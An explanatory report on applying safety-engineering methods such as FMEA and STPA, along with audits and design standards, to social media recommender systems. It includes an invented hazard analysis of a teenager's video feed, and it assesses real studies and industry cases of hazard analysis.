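# Safety engineering for recommender systems: hazard analysis, audits and design standards for children

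## What is a recommender system, and what does safety engineering ask of a product?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, usually by predicting how the user will react to them. Recommender systems fill the main feeds of TikTok, YouTube, Instagram, Facebook and X. They also choose the video that plays next, the accounts a site suggests and many of the notifications users receive. Safety engineering is an older, separate field. Safety engineers look for ways a design could hurt people, preferably before the product is built, and then change the design. They have done this for aircraft, missiles, nuclear plants and medical devices.

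Lawmakers have recently brought recommender systems and safety engineering together. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) counts more than 75 bills on social media algorithms that US state legislators introduced in 2023 and 2024, many of them to protect young people. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Whether safety engineering methods suit a feed depends first on how the feed works.

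### How a feed is built

A large platform may hold billions of items, and a user who opens the app expects a full screen at once, so engineers build the feed in stages. Moehring and colleagues, a group of academics, former platform staff and campaigners, describe four stages. First, the platform removes items that break its rules. Second, a fast, rough search gathers candidates the user might want, typically a few hundred. Third, the ranking stage, which requires more computation, uses a statistical model to estimate how likely the user is to click on each candidate, like it, comment on it or keep watching it, and a formula combines those estimates into a single score. Finally, the software adjusts the order, for instance to stop one prolific author from filling the screen.

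The predictions are based on what similar users did when they saw similar posts, as Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). Platforms rely mostly on recorded behaviour because they have so much of it. Someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years and skips half the videos leaves a record of more than half a million videos.

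The score itself is simple arithmetic. X (2026), in the notes that accompany the code for its For You feed, gives the usual form:

*score = the sum, over all actions, of (weight × predicted probability of the action)*

X's model predicts whether a user will take each of fifteen actions, including replying to a post, reposting it, pausing over it and blocking its author. Likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights, so a post that seems likely to annoy the user ranks lower.

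Suppose a feed counts only likes and comments, and its engineers give likes a weight of 1 and comments a weight of 15. Post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a comment. Post B has a 20% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a comment.

- Post A: (1 × 0.10) + (15 × 0.02) = 0.40
- Post B: (1 × 0.20) + (15 × 0.005) = 0.275

Post A ranks first, although the user is twice as likely to like post B. If the engineers cut the weight of a comment to 6, post B ranks first (0.23 against 0.22), even though nothing about the posts or the user has changed.

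The probabilities here are too high for real life. Users engage with fewer than 1% of the recommended posts they see on most platforms, and a little over 5% on TikTok, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. The lopsided weights are realistic, though. In 2023 Twitter (now X) became the first major platform to publish its formula, as Narayanan noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* According to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, a like counted for half a retweet and a reply for 27 retweets, so one reply counted as much as 54 likes. Platforms often adjust such numbers, and Twitter updated its file once within weeks.

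Companies predict engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as watching, clicking, liking, commenting or returning, partly because they sell more advertisements when users spend more time on the platform. Engagement is also easy to measure. A company may want contented users who are still around in five years, but it has no good way to tell whether the next video serves that goal, whereas it learns within seconds whether the user watched. It therefore uses engagement as a proxy, which can be a poor one. Until 2012, for example, YouTube ranked videos by the chance of a click, and uploaders responded with misleading and sexualised thumbnails. YouTube then switched to expected watch time.

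### The loop between users, creators and the feed

A user's reactions become training data for later predictions. The data are skewed because people can react only to what they see and give more attention to posts near the top, so engineers have to separate a post's appeal from the effect of its position. Small differences between posts can also compound. In an example from the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, a post that is 10% more engaging than another might end up with a hundred times the audience.

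Changing a recommender's weights alters what people make as well as what they see, because creators watch how their posts perform and adapt. A former social media producer at Fox News recalled deliberately posting divisive material because it drew comments. American politicians grew less civil on Twitter, where incivility earned them attention.

In 2018 Facebook adopted a score called "meaningful social interactions" to show people more from friends and family and less from brands and media companies. Its engineers gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like. By 2019 the company had realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and in 2020 it cut the weight of a reshare to 1.5. Comments kept a high weight, and Narayanan suspects that the change also backfired, by favouring posts that bait people into commenting, but he is inferring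 this from leaked documents that mostly stop in the first half of 2020.

People disagree about how much of this to blame on the software. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that posts close to breaking the rules draw more engagement almost regardless of subject, even from people who say afterwards that they disliked them, and he called this pattern natural. Moehring and colleagues dispute that it is natural, because ranking rewards creators for making such posts. Narayanan argues that neither users nor algorithms alone explain the pattern, and that researchers are not yet close to being able to trace the loops between them. That seems the safest reading, and it means that a feed is hard to test the way one would test a valve, because the public is part of the system.

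### The harms that critics allege

Critics say that feeds show people harmful items, such as encouragement to self-harm or graphic violence, and encourage compulsive use, which harms people's sleep and well-being even when no single video is objectionable. A run of recommendations may narrow towards one theme, such as extreme dieting, and do harm through repetition, a pattern known as a rabbit hole. Account suggestions may lead users to people who harass them or make unwanted sexual advances. Feeds may spread private images or personal details that someone else has posted. Critics also blame feeds for harms to whole societies, chiefly polarisation, loss of trust and the spread of false information. Common Sense Media's *Recommendation Systems in Social Media*, a review by an American children's advocacy group, adds that feeds often treat children like adults. It also credits recommender systems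 with real benefits, such as helping people find new interests and others who share them.

The research firm Pattrn.AI examined such claims for Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. Its report, *Evaluating recommender systems in relation to the dissemination of illegal and harmful content* (Howard, Neudert and colleagues, 2023), concludes that asking whether recommender systems in general cause harm has little value, because companies can build them in so many ways. According to the report, it is more useful to ask which design choices raise or lower the risk on a given service, and a safety engineer would start with the same question.

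### Where safety engineering came from

Formal safety engineering dates mostly from the years after the Second World War. *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003), by Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, describes how it developed in different industries. Nuclear engineers set several independent barriers between the fuel and the public. Chemical companies, under pressure from insurers, called their approach "loss prevention". Airliner builders kept their designs fairly stable, investigated each crash and fixed its cause before flying again. This approach, known as "fly-fix-fly", works well if designs change slowly and the first accident is bearable.

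Nuclear missiles met neither condition. In the 1950s the US Air Force made each designer responsible for the safety of his own part of the Atlas missile, but made nobody responsible for the whole. Within 18 months of the 71 Atlas F missiles entering service, four had blown up in their silos. The Air Force had usually blamed its accidents on pilots, but the missiles had none. The elevator in one silo had counterweights that could handle lifting a fuelled missile to the surface for launch, but its designers had not considered that after an exercise the missile would have to come back down, still full of fuel. On the first attempt to lower one, the drive held until the last five feet, and then the missile fell.

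In 1962 the Air Force issued the first military specification for system safety, and the Minuteman missile became the first weapon with a formal safety programme written into its contract. NASA built up a similar programme after the Apollo fire of 1967, which killed three astronauts. The Department of Defense issued a general standard, MIL-STD-882, in 1969. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) credit safety engineering with large reductions in accidents in fields such as aerospace and medical devices, and argue for trying it on machine learning.

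One of the two ideas from this tradition that matter most for feeds is the difference between safety and reliability. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, but Leveson (2013), in *An Introduction to System Safety*, points out that serious accidents have happened with every part working as specified. Her example is the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft unfolded its legs, their sensors gave off false signals. The software treated these as a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the ground, although no part had broken. Similarly, a feed that fills up with divisive posts because people comment on them may be doing what its engineers built it to do, in which case a search for faulty components would not find the problem.

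The other idea is to start safety work early. Leveson writes that 70 to 90% of the design decisions that affect safety are made in the first stages of a project, before detailed design begins. That figure comes from a 1980 book, and it fits a missile better than a feed whose engineers keep changing the weights after launch. Safety work on a feed has to happen before each significant change as well as before the first release.

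### The vocabulary

A *loss* is an outcome that the people responsible for a system have decided is unacceptable, such as serious injury to a user. A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to a loss under some conditions. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) uses the example of a nuclear plant to explain the difference. Whether a leak of radioactive material kills anyone depends partly on the wind and the distance to the nearest town. The plant's engineers can't control either of those, but they can control the leak, so the leak is the hazard they work on.

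A hazard also has to be something the system should never do. "Aircraft in flight" is not a hazard, even though crashes begin there, because aircraft are meant to fly. Similarly, "the feed keeps showing a teenager videos that encourage self-harm" is a hazard, but "a teenager is watching videos" is not. Each hazard can be restated as a *safety constraint*, a condition the system must always meet so that the hazard does not arise. If the hazard is two aircraft flying too close together, the constraint is that aircraft must keep a minimum distance apart. Engineers decide later how aircraft will keep that distance, because specifying a device too early can rule out a better one.

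*Risk* combines the severity of a harm with its probability. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a later edition of the 1969 standard, rates each combination in a grid. A hazard that could kill someone is a "serious" risk if a death is unlikely but possible in the life of an item, and a "medium" risk if a death is so unlikely that one can assume it will not happen.

A *mitigation* is a change meant to make a harm less likely or less severe. The Department of Defense ranks mitigations by how well they tend to work, from best to worst: removing the hazard, altering the design to reduce the risk, adding protective devices, adding warning devices, and using signs, procedures, training and protective clothing. Warnings and training never count as eliminating a hazard. A pop-up that suggests taking a break from a feed ranks low on this scale. *Residual risk* is the risk judged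 to remain after mitigations, and there is nearly always some. Under the military standard, an official with the proper authority must formally accept the known risks before anyone is exposed to them.

### Four practices that are easy to confuse

Regulators and companies borrow from safety engineering in several ways, which differ in who does the work, when they do it, and what anyone is required to do in response to the results.

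| Practice | Who does it | When | With what power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Engineers, usually the company's own | From the first concept, and again when the design changes | None alone; managers must adopt the constraints it yields |
| Design review and risk assessment | The company | Review before release; assessment often on a running service | A review can stop a release; an assessment can only inform one |
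| Independent audit | A hired outside firm, or unpaid outsiders such as academics | Usually after release | Findings that a regulator, the public or the company may act on |
| Design standards | Regulators, legislators or standards bodies write them; companies apply them | Before design starts, and for as long as the product runs | Considerable if law stands behind them, otherwise little |

Methods of hazard analysis include Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), which examines a system part by part, and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which examines how the whole system is controlled. The best-known design standard for children is the UK's Age Appropriate Design Code, or Children's Code, a statutory data protection code.

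"Audit" can mean a compliance audit or a behavioural audit. In a compliance audit, such as the DSA requires, a firm hired by the platform checks whether the platform meets legal requirements. In a behavioural audit, researchers measure what a recommender system shows, either by feeding it inputs through test accounts that imitate users or by collecting real users' feeds. The hired firm can ask to see inside the company, but the company is its client. Outside researchers don't work for the company, but they lack that access. Howard and colleagues note that without platform data, researchers struggle to learn how recommendations differ between users.

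A company can carry out any of these practices well without making users safer. It may find a risk and not record it, or document the risk thoroughly and release the product unchanged. Changing the product may not help either, as was perhaps the case when Facebook reduced the weight of reshares but still gave comments the most weight.

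## How does hazard analysis work, and what would it find in a video feed?

Safety engineers begin with a structured search for hazards. They use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to find hazards in the separate parts of a design, and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find hazards in how the whole system is controlled. The two methods would produce rather different lists of hazards for a video feed.

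### FMEA: one part at a time

Engineers have used FMEA on the space shuttle and in American nuclear plants. As Rismani and colleagues describe it, the work has seven steps:

1. List what each part, or each step of a process, has to do.
2. List the ways it could fail to do it, called failure modes.
3. Write down the effect of each failure and score its severity from 1 to 10.
4. Write down the cause and score how likely it is to occur, again from 1 to 10.
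5. List the controls that might catch the failure and score detection from 1 to 10.
6. Multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number.
7. Recommend actions, starting with the highest numbers.

*risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detectability*

On the detection scale, a 10 usually means the controls would almost certainly miss the failure. Rismani and colleagues describe the scale in the opposite order, from least to most likely to be detected, but that would give easily caught failures higher risk numbers.

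Here are two invented failures in a video app. In one, a filter that should keep self-harm videos away from teenagers misses some because the makers use coded words. The team rates this 9 for severity, 4 for occurrence (it should be fairly rare) and 8 for detection (nobody is likely to notice), which gives 9 × 4 × 8 = 288. In the other, the app loses a child's age when she logs in on a new phone, and it shows her the adult feed for a few days. The team rates this 8 for severity, 6 for occurrence and 6 for detection, and 8 × 6 × 6 is also 288.

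The two failures need different fixes, which the final column alone does not show. Coded words keep changing, so the company needs people who regularly check what teenagers are being shown and update the filter. The lost-age problem can be fixed permanently by having the app use the children's settings whenever it has no age on file.

The combined score is also less reliable than it looks. The individual scores are rough ranks, but the formula treats a severity of 8 as twice as bad as a severity of 4. If one engineer thinks the coded words deserve a 5 for occurrence instead of a 4, the combined score jumps from 288 to 360. A failure that could kill someone but is rare and easy to catch (10 × 2 × 2 = 40) ranks below a nuisance that scores 4 on everything (64), so a careful team would look at severity separately.

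### A ranker with nothing broken

FMEA's main problem with feeds begins in step 1, so better arithmetic would not fix it. Suppose the team enters the ranking model in its table and gives its function as "put first the videos the user is most likely to finish". The model could fail at this by crashing, running on old data or mixing up two users' histories. These failures are all worth finding, but they don't include the case where the model correctly predicts that a girl will finish videos about dieting and puts them first, because the model is then performing its stated function.

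Such a model can turn a small preference into a long run of similar videos. Say it has 500 candidate videos, 50 of them about dieting or appearance, and it correctly estimates that she has a 60% chance of finishing each of those and a 50% chance of finishing each of the others. When the software sorts the videos by score, all 50 dieting and appearance videos come first, and she could scroll for half an hour and see nothing else. Real feeds usually adjust the order somewhat, but a rule against repeating an author, for example, would not help if the 50 videos came from 50 authors.

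An analyst could rewrite the function as "put first the videos the user will enjoy without being harmed", and the dieting videos would then count as a failure. Rismani and colleagues cite a similar proposal, a list of "social failure modes" for machine learning. This is an improvement, but the new entry still belongs to one component, whereas the feed narrows because the model, the girl and the video makers react to one another. Leveson and Thomas (2018) point out that methods like FMEA work if parts behave the same way alone as they do together, and if there are no feedback loops. A recommender system has a feedback loop because it learns from the behaviour it influences.

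### Accidents as problems of control

STPA is based on a theory of accidents called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Engineers using older methods treat an accident as a chain of events. For example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes, the weakened tank bursts under pressure, and the fragments injure someone. The engineers prevent the accident by breaking the chain, perhaps with thicker metal or a barrier around the tank.

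STAMP includes these chains and adds accidents caused by a combination of parts that each work as intended. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a car rental company in Washington State that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the ferries' movement triggered the device, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived to drag the cars off.

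STAMP treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which can be a person or a program, gives commands to a process and receives feedback about it. The controller's picture of the current state of the process is called its *process model*, and if that picture is wrong, a sensible-looking command can be dangerous. For example, the pedals in a flight simulator at the University of Graz kept breaking, although identical pedals lasted well in real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop. The simulator's software left out the dip, so the pilots did not know they had stopped and kept pressing. The best repair was to add the missing feedback rather than buy stronger pedals or blame the pilots.

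### The four steps of STPA

Leveson and Thomas explain the method with the automatic brakes of an airliner.

1. **Name the losses and hazards.** The analysts agree on the losses they want to prevent, list the hazards that could lead to them, and turn each hazard into a safety constraint. The handbook recommends no more than about seven to ten hazards. It also advises against using the word "unsafe" in them, since the point of the list is to spell out what unsafe means.
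2. **Draw the control structure.** This is a diagram of who controls what, with commands running down the page and feedback running up. It includes people and organisations as well as machines. An arrow from air traffic control to a pilot means only that the controller can give an instruction, and the analysts do not assume that the pilot will obey.
3. **Find the unsafe control actions.** The analysts take each command and ask about four ways it could be dangerous. The command may be *not given*: the brakes do not come on when the aircraft lands. It may be *given when unsafe*: they come on during take-off. It may come at the *wrong time or in the wrong order*: they come on too long after touchdown. Or it may be *stopped too soon or kept up too long*: they release before the aircraft has slowed enough to taxi.
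4. **Write the loss scenarios.** These explain how an unsafe control action could come about. On a wet runway, for instance, the wheels may skim over the water and turn too slowly, so the brake controller registers that the aircraft is still in the air. The analysts also write scenarios in which the controller gives the right command and something else prevents it from taking effect.

An entry in step 3 has to state the circumstances in which a command is dangerous, because engineers would never build in a command that was always dangerous. An entry stays on the list even if there is a backup, since the backup might fail too.

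STPA does not produce probabilities or a priority number. Analysts can rank their findings by how bad the resulting loss would be, but if ten findings lead to the same loss, they cannot use STPA to tell which is most likely. Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA finds more than competing methods do should be judged by independent tests.

### An illustrative example: a 14-year-old and body-image videos

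This example, including its figures, is invented. A 14-year-old girl has an account on a short-video app and lingers on videos about dieting, "perfect" bodies and weight loss. The company's analysts want to know how its feed could harm her.

They begin with one loss and one hazard.

- **Loss:** a user suffers serious physical or psychological harm, such as an eating disorder.
- **Hazard:** the feed of a user under 18 is concentrated on body image.
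- **Safety constraints:** the feed of a user under 18 must not become concentrated on body image. If it does, the system must detect this and restore variety.

A single video about dieting does not count as a hazard here. Next, the analysts set out the control structure, from the top down.

| Controller | What it can do | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Senior managers | Set targets, assign staff, approve or stop a release | Watch time, number of daily users, revenue, bad press |
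| Product team | Choose the weights and rules of the feed | Trial results, mostly on engagement |
| Moderators | Remove a video or bar it from under-18 accounts | Users' reports and automatic flags, one video at a time |
| Ranking model | Select the next video | Pauses, likes, skips, finished videos |
| Parents | Set a time limit, talk to her, take the phone away | Her total minutes per day, and what they notice at home |
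| The user | Watch, skip, ask for fewer videos of a kind, close the app | The next video, and how she feels |

The right-hand column shows that the managers, the product team, the ranking model and the parents all have some measure of how much the girl watches, but none of them receives information about the videos' combined effect. The moderators do look at content, but they judge each video separately, and each one may be harmless by itself. Only the girl knows how the videos make her feel, and the app never asks her. The diagram also shows control running both ways between her and the feed, since skipping a video changes what the feed shows her, but she can only skip videos it has already selected.

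The analysts then go through the commands and ask the four questions. They might find the following, among others.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Missing feedback | Safety constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The ranking model does not bring in other themes when body-image videos already fill much of the girl's recent feed | A running count of themes for each user | Of any 20 consecutive videos recommended to a user under 18, no more than 3 may be about body image |
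| Given when unsafe | The product team raises the weight of watch time for under-18s after a trial that measured only engagement | What the extra viewing consisted of, and how users felt afterwards | No ranking change goes to all under-18s until a trial has also measured themes and users' own ratings, and both are within limits set beforehand |
| Wrong time or order | Moderators bar an extreme dieting video from under-18 accounts only after it has spread among them | How fast a video is spreading among under-18s; the girl does not report videos that hold her attention | A moderator must review any weight-loss video before 1,000 under-18s have seen it |
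| Stopped too soon | The girl asks for fewer body-image videos, and the ranking model cuts them for a few days and then brings them back | Whether she still wants them gone | For 90 days after such a request, no more than 1 in 100 recommended videos may be on that theme, unless she withdraws it |

Engineers can test each of these constraints. For the cap in the top row, they could set up a test account with a registered age of 14, have it linger on every body-image video, and record the next 1,000 recommendations. Those contain 981 overlapping runs of 20 videos (1 to 20, 2 to 21 and so on), and the feed fails if any run has more than three body-image videos. The runs need to overlap because, if the engineers checked only separate blocks of 20, the feed could put three body-image videos at the end of one block and three at the start of the next. The girl would then see six in a row, and the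 feed would still pass the test.

The last step is to explain how the unsafe control actions could arise. In one scenario for the top row, the girl pauses over a video called "What I eat in a day". She is comparing herself with the woman in it and feels worse, but the ranking model receives only the length of the pause, which counts as interest, so it selects more videos of the same kind. The model has a rule against repeating authors, but the product team has never thought to write one for themes, because its managers judge the team by watch time, which is going up.

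Nothing in this scenario has broken, and the company could address the problem at several levels. It could ask users how they feel about what they have just watched, write the missing rule, or change how it judges the product team. If it only writes the rule, the team will still have an incentive to look for other ways to raise watch time.

In other scenarios, the app already has a cap. The software may label one video "food", another "fitness" and another "fashion", even though all three are about being thin, so the count never reaches the limit. Or the cap may work in the main feed, but a notification takes the girl to one creator's page, where videos on the same theme play one after another. The analysts would then add constraints on the accuracy of the labels and on every place in the app where videos play automatically.

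The parents are a harder case. They may not step in because she still watches for an hour a day, even though the videos have changed completely. The company could give them the missing feedback by telling them which themes she watches, but the same report would expose a teenager who was privately watching videos about being gay or about violence at home. STPA can show that a controller lacks information, but someone still has to decide whether the controller should have it.

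The cap would leave some risk too. If the girl watches 300 videos a day, 3 in every 20 still comes to 45 videos about body image, so the company might need a daily limit as well. A crude cap would also hold back videos by people recovering from an eating disorder, which might do her good. This kind of analysis can show that a company needs a limit, but not that 3 in 20 is the right one. The company would have to run experiments to find that out. Leveson and Thomas leave such figures in their brake example as "TBD", to be determined.

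### Two analyses of real platforms

Two master's students at Delft University of Technology, who had the same two supervisors, have applied STPA to real platforms. Tran (2025), in *Understanding unreflective habit formation on TikTok as a system safety problem*, studied how people in Vietnam come to use TikTok without really deciding to, and interviewed 12 female university students in Hue. Most of them opened the app when they were bored, tired or had time to spare. Only one had turned off its notifications, and one who had set a time limit said she overrode it when she was absorbed.

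Tran named three losses: time, the ability to concentrate, and the freedom to develop an identity, which a narrow feed might limit by fixing a young woman in one image of herself. The evidence for these losses is thin, consisting of the interviews and earlier writing, and Tran acknowledges that the thesis does not show empirically that they occur. The single hazard is that users open TikTok without thinking when they are bored, stressed or have free time.

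From this Tran derived 17 unsafe control actions, each with a matching constraint. For example, the app lets users dismiss their own screen-time alarms, and the recommender keeps serving favourite topics when a session has "already been too long". None of the 17 is of the wrong-time type, although a midnight notification seems to qualify. Many of the constraints also lack a numerical threshold. TikTok could not test whether it had responded properly to an overlong session until someone defined how long is too long, and Tran leaves such thresholds to experts.

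The thesis is probably most useful for tracing the problem from the app's features up to the company's leaders. Fifteen of the unsafe control actions concern features of the app. Tran attributes them to the other two, in which the development team relies on engagement figures to choose its data and design its features. The team relies on these figures because TikTok's leaders care about engagement, which brings in advertising and sales. Tran therefore addresses the recommendations to the Vietnamese government rather than to TikTok. They include research on the harm in Vietnam, recognition of it in law, measures of user well-being (such as how many people are still on the app late at night), screen-time limits that users cannot simply dismiss, and strict rules for "streaks", which reward friends for messaging each other every day. Tran wants the rules to cover all platforms, because users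 could otherwise move to one with the same features.

Tran also found that STPA fitted the subject badly in places. Unlike a crash, the loss of a student's ability to concentrate can't be traced to a particular moment, so Tran treated each impulsive opening of the app as the event to prevent. Tran also argues that most of the handbook's categories of cause, including inadequate feedback, are of little use here because they concern physical parts that malfunction, whereas TikTok's features work as intended. That reading seems too narrow, because Leveson and Thomas explicitly include cases in which the designers never provided the necessary feedback. A feed that detects a pause but not the distress behind it is a good example.

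For the other thesis, *Mitigating Mental Health Misinformation on Instagram*, Zanon Brenck (2025) interviewed ten Brazilians aged 20 to 33, nearly all of them university-educated. The loss it analyses is a decline in users' mental well-being after repeated exposure to misleading or distressing posts about mental health. It identifies three hazards: people diagnose or treat themselves based on unverified posts, the algorithm favours engaging posts whether or not they are accurate, and financial incentives weaken moderation.

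The interviews led Zanon Brenck to revise a constraint that had allowed Instagram's algorithm to promote only content verified by reliable health sources. The interviewees worried more that the feed kept giving them more of whatever they had already watched, so the revised constraint requires the system to introduce contrasting material from time to time. Zanon Brenck then found one unsafe control action of each of the four types. The algorithm may fail to introduce different content, introduce content that is too similar, do so too late, or stop too early. One interviewee had described something like the last of these, when posts that upset her eventually came back after she had deliberately avoided them.

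Zanon Brenck made four recommendations:

- an "echo chamber breaker", a separate algorithm that watches for repetition and inserts posts from verified institutions
- warnings on posts about mental health, with a suggestion to seek professional help
- verified accounts for trustworthy health institutions
- a setting with which users can choose to see only verified health content

The echo chamber breaker resembles the theme cap in the invented example. An interviewee suggested that if, say, 80% of what someone watches is about anxiety, one in every five Reels (Instagram's short videos) should come from a competent body. Those videos would presumably also be about anxiety, so the breaker, unlike the cap, would leave the feed just as concentrated on the theme. The user would get better information, which makes sense if the problem is false advice. But for the 14-year-old, four dieting videos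 followed by one from a hospital would not be much of an improvement. Zanon Brenck also concedes that people in an echo chamber may have learned to distrust outside voices, in which case showing them more of those voices is not enough.

The other recommendations vary in strength. Warnings rank near the bottom of the US military's list of safety measures because they leave the hazard in place. The setting for verified content gives users real control, but only if they find it and switch it on, and Tran's interviews suggest that many would not. Zanon Brenck noticed that this setting and the echo chamber breaker would both control the same feed and might interfere with each other, a problem that FMEA could easily miss. The thesis therefore recommends that the user's choice take priority.

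Neither thesis reports that TikTok or Instagram acted on its recommendations, or that anyone has tried them. Both students worked from outside the companies. Tran reconstructed TikTok's safety organisation from its job advertisements, and suggests that later researchers interview the staff. Zanon Brenck did not interview Instagram's designers or moderators, and says that the four measures still need testing, for example by giving some users a more varied feed and comparing their reactions with those of users with the ordinary feed.

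## How good is hazard analysis at finding problems?

Engineers have used hazard analysis for decades, but controlled tests of it are scarce. A good test would give several teams the same design with known flaws, then count how many flaws each team found and how many of its warnings were false alarms. A better test would also follow the product after release to see whether fewer people got hurt. Most published studies only report the hazards that a team wrote down.

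### Three methods on the same systems

The closest thing to such a test is a classroom experiment. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) asked 21 students at the University of Stuttgart to analyse the software in train doors, a car's anti-lock brakes and the device that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision. The students used FMEA, STPA and fault tree analysis. In fault tree analysis, engineers start from an accident and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

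The participants worked in three groups of seven. Every group used all three methods, applying each to a different system. For each task, the group had two hours of training and then two hours to agree on a list of safety requirements for the software.

| Method | Share of all requirements listed | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |
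| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

Of the three methods, STPA produced the most requirements and took the longest. It produced 36% more requirements than FMEA in 23% more time, so the extra time probably does not explain the whole gap. The students found the three methods about equally easy to use.

The first column is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers call it "recall", which normally means the share of all existing items that a search finds. Nobody knew how many requirements the three systems needed, so the researchers divided each method's count by the total from all three methods. The three averages add up to 100%, so either no two methods produced the same requirement, which is hard to believe, or the researchers counted duplicates separately. In both cases, a method gets a high score by listing many requirements, and a danger that all three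 methods missed would not lower any method's score.

The second column may favour STPA, because the researchers sorted the requirements into types partly with a scheme from a book by Nancy Leveson, who invented the method. STPA's lead over FMEA in that column is small, and each average comes from only three group reports. Leveson also worked on an earlier comparison, cited by Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, in which STPA found hazards in an aircraft's wheel brakes that the aerospace industry's standard process had left out, especially ones involving software and people.

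The experiment is evidence that beginners with a little training write down more requirements with STPA than with the older methods, but professionals with years of practice in FMEA might not.

### Google's outages

In 2021, Google published a pilot study of hazard analysis on real systems, which aimed to prevent outages rather than injuries. Mylius (2025) summarises it in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*. Two engineers worked on the pilot part-time for five months. Based on the defects they found, Google judged that the analysis "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents" if someone had done it beforehand.

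A judgement of this kind shows that STPA can lead engineers to defects that matter, because the incidents really happened. It also suggests the method is practical, since it took less than ten months of one person's time. But it is much weaker evidence that STPA would have prevented the incidents. A cause is easier to spot in a diagram once you know how the system failed, so a fair test would need analysts who had never heard of the incidents. To prevent the incidents, someone would also have had to pick the right defects out of the full list, and managers would have had to pay for the repairs. Two good engineers who spent five months studying the same systems without STPA might have found the defects too.

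A later case from Google Maps avoids the hindsight problem, because the engineers found the flaw in a design document. Klein, Holthaus and Barroso (2025) explain in *STPA for Software Systems* that Maps receives lists of road closures from outside organisations. The planned software would compare each new list with the previous one and send only the differences to the map. If 25th Street closed and the instruction to mark it as closed got lost, the next list would still include the street, so the software would find no difference and never resend the instruction. The map would go on showing a closed road as open, even though every component had done what its designers intended.

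The engineers changed the design so that the software also received feedback on what the map was showing. Klein and colleagues report that this took 26 engineer-hours and would have taken months if the flaw had come to light later. They say the incident "never happened" because of STPA. The flaw was real, since anyone can trace it through the design, but ordinary testing might have caught it before drivers encountered it.

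Missing feedback also led to a 2021 outage at Google, which *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) uses to explain the method. An automatic tool there reduces the computing resources reserved for any service that seems not to need them. It received a figure for one critical service that was far too low, and it scheduled a large cut. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that someone could object, but the system sent no warning of the cut. When the cut took effect, it caused a significant outage.

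According to Falzone and Treynor Sloss, Google's analyses have since found hundreds of ways in which its systems could fail, and each analysis took some weeks of engineers' time. They also say that engineers often understand the feedback in a system less well than the commands. The invented feed for a 14-year-old had the same weakness. However, Falzone and Treynor Sloss don't report whether outages became rarer, or how teams that used STPA compared with teams that did not. Google also has the advantage of soon learning when a service has gone down, whereas a social media company may never find out that its feed contributed to an eating disorder.

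### Aviation's record and the Nimrod

Aviation has become far safer since engineers adopted hazard analysis, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from hazard analysis. Over the same decades, manufacturers built more reliable engines, investigators worked out why aircraft had crashed, regulators made airlines act on the findings, and pilots trained in better simulators. Nobody has a comparison group of similar airliners whose makers did everything else but skipped the hazard analysis. Hazard analysis and the other changes also influenced each other. Analysts learn which hazards to look for from crash investigations, and engineers have used hazard analysis on safety equipment such as collision warning devices.

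Rismani and colleagues note that when the medical device and car industries adopted safety engineering, regulation and the way companies were organised also changed. A platform that copied only the analysis would leave out much of what may have made safety engineering work in those industries.

Some industries also require a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Hazard analysis produces the list of dangers that the argument must address. Mylius argues that without a systematic search for hazards, nobody can be very confident that a safety case covers everything important. The safety case for one British military aircraft went badly wrong.

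On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod for the Ministry of Defence over the previous few years, and another company, QinetiQ, was supposed to give independent advice on it. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaped fuel had probably ignited on a pipe carrying very hot air. The design had contained this danger for decades, and he found that a careful safety case would have revealed it.

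In the Nimrod safety case, BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". The people involved assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and the safety case became a paperwork exercise. It may have been worse than having no document, since it reassured people who might otherwise have inspected the pipe.

### Trials on machine learning

Researchers have also tried these methods on systems that learn from data, which are closer to recommender systems. In 2022 Rismani and colleagues asked 30 people who assess the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies what they thought of FMEA and STPA. The interviewer introduced each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it with them for another ten.

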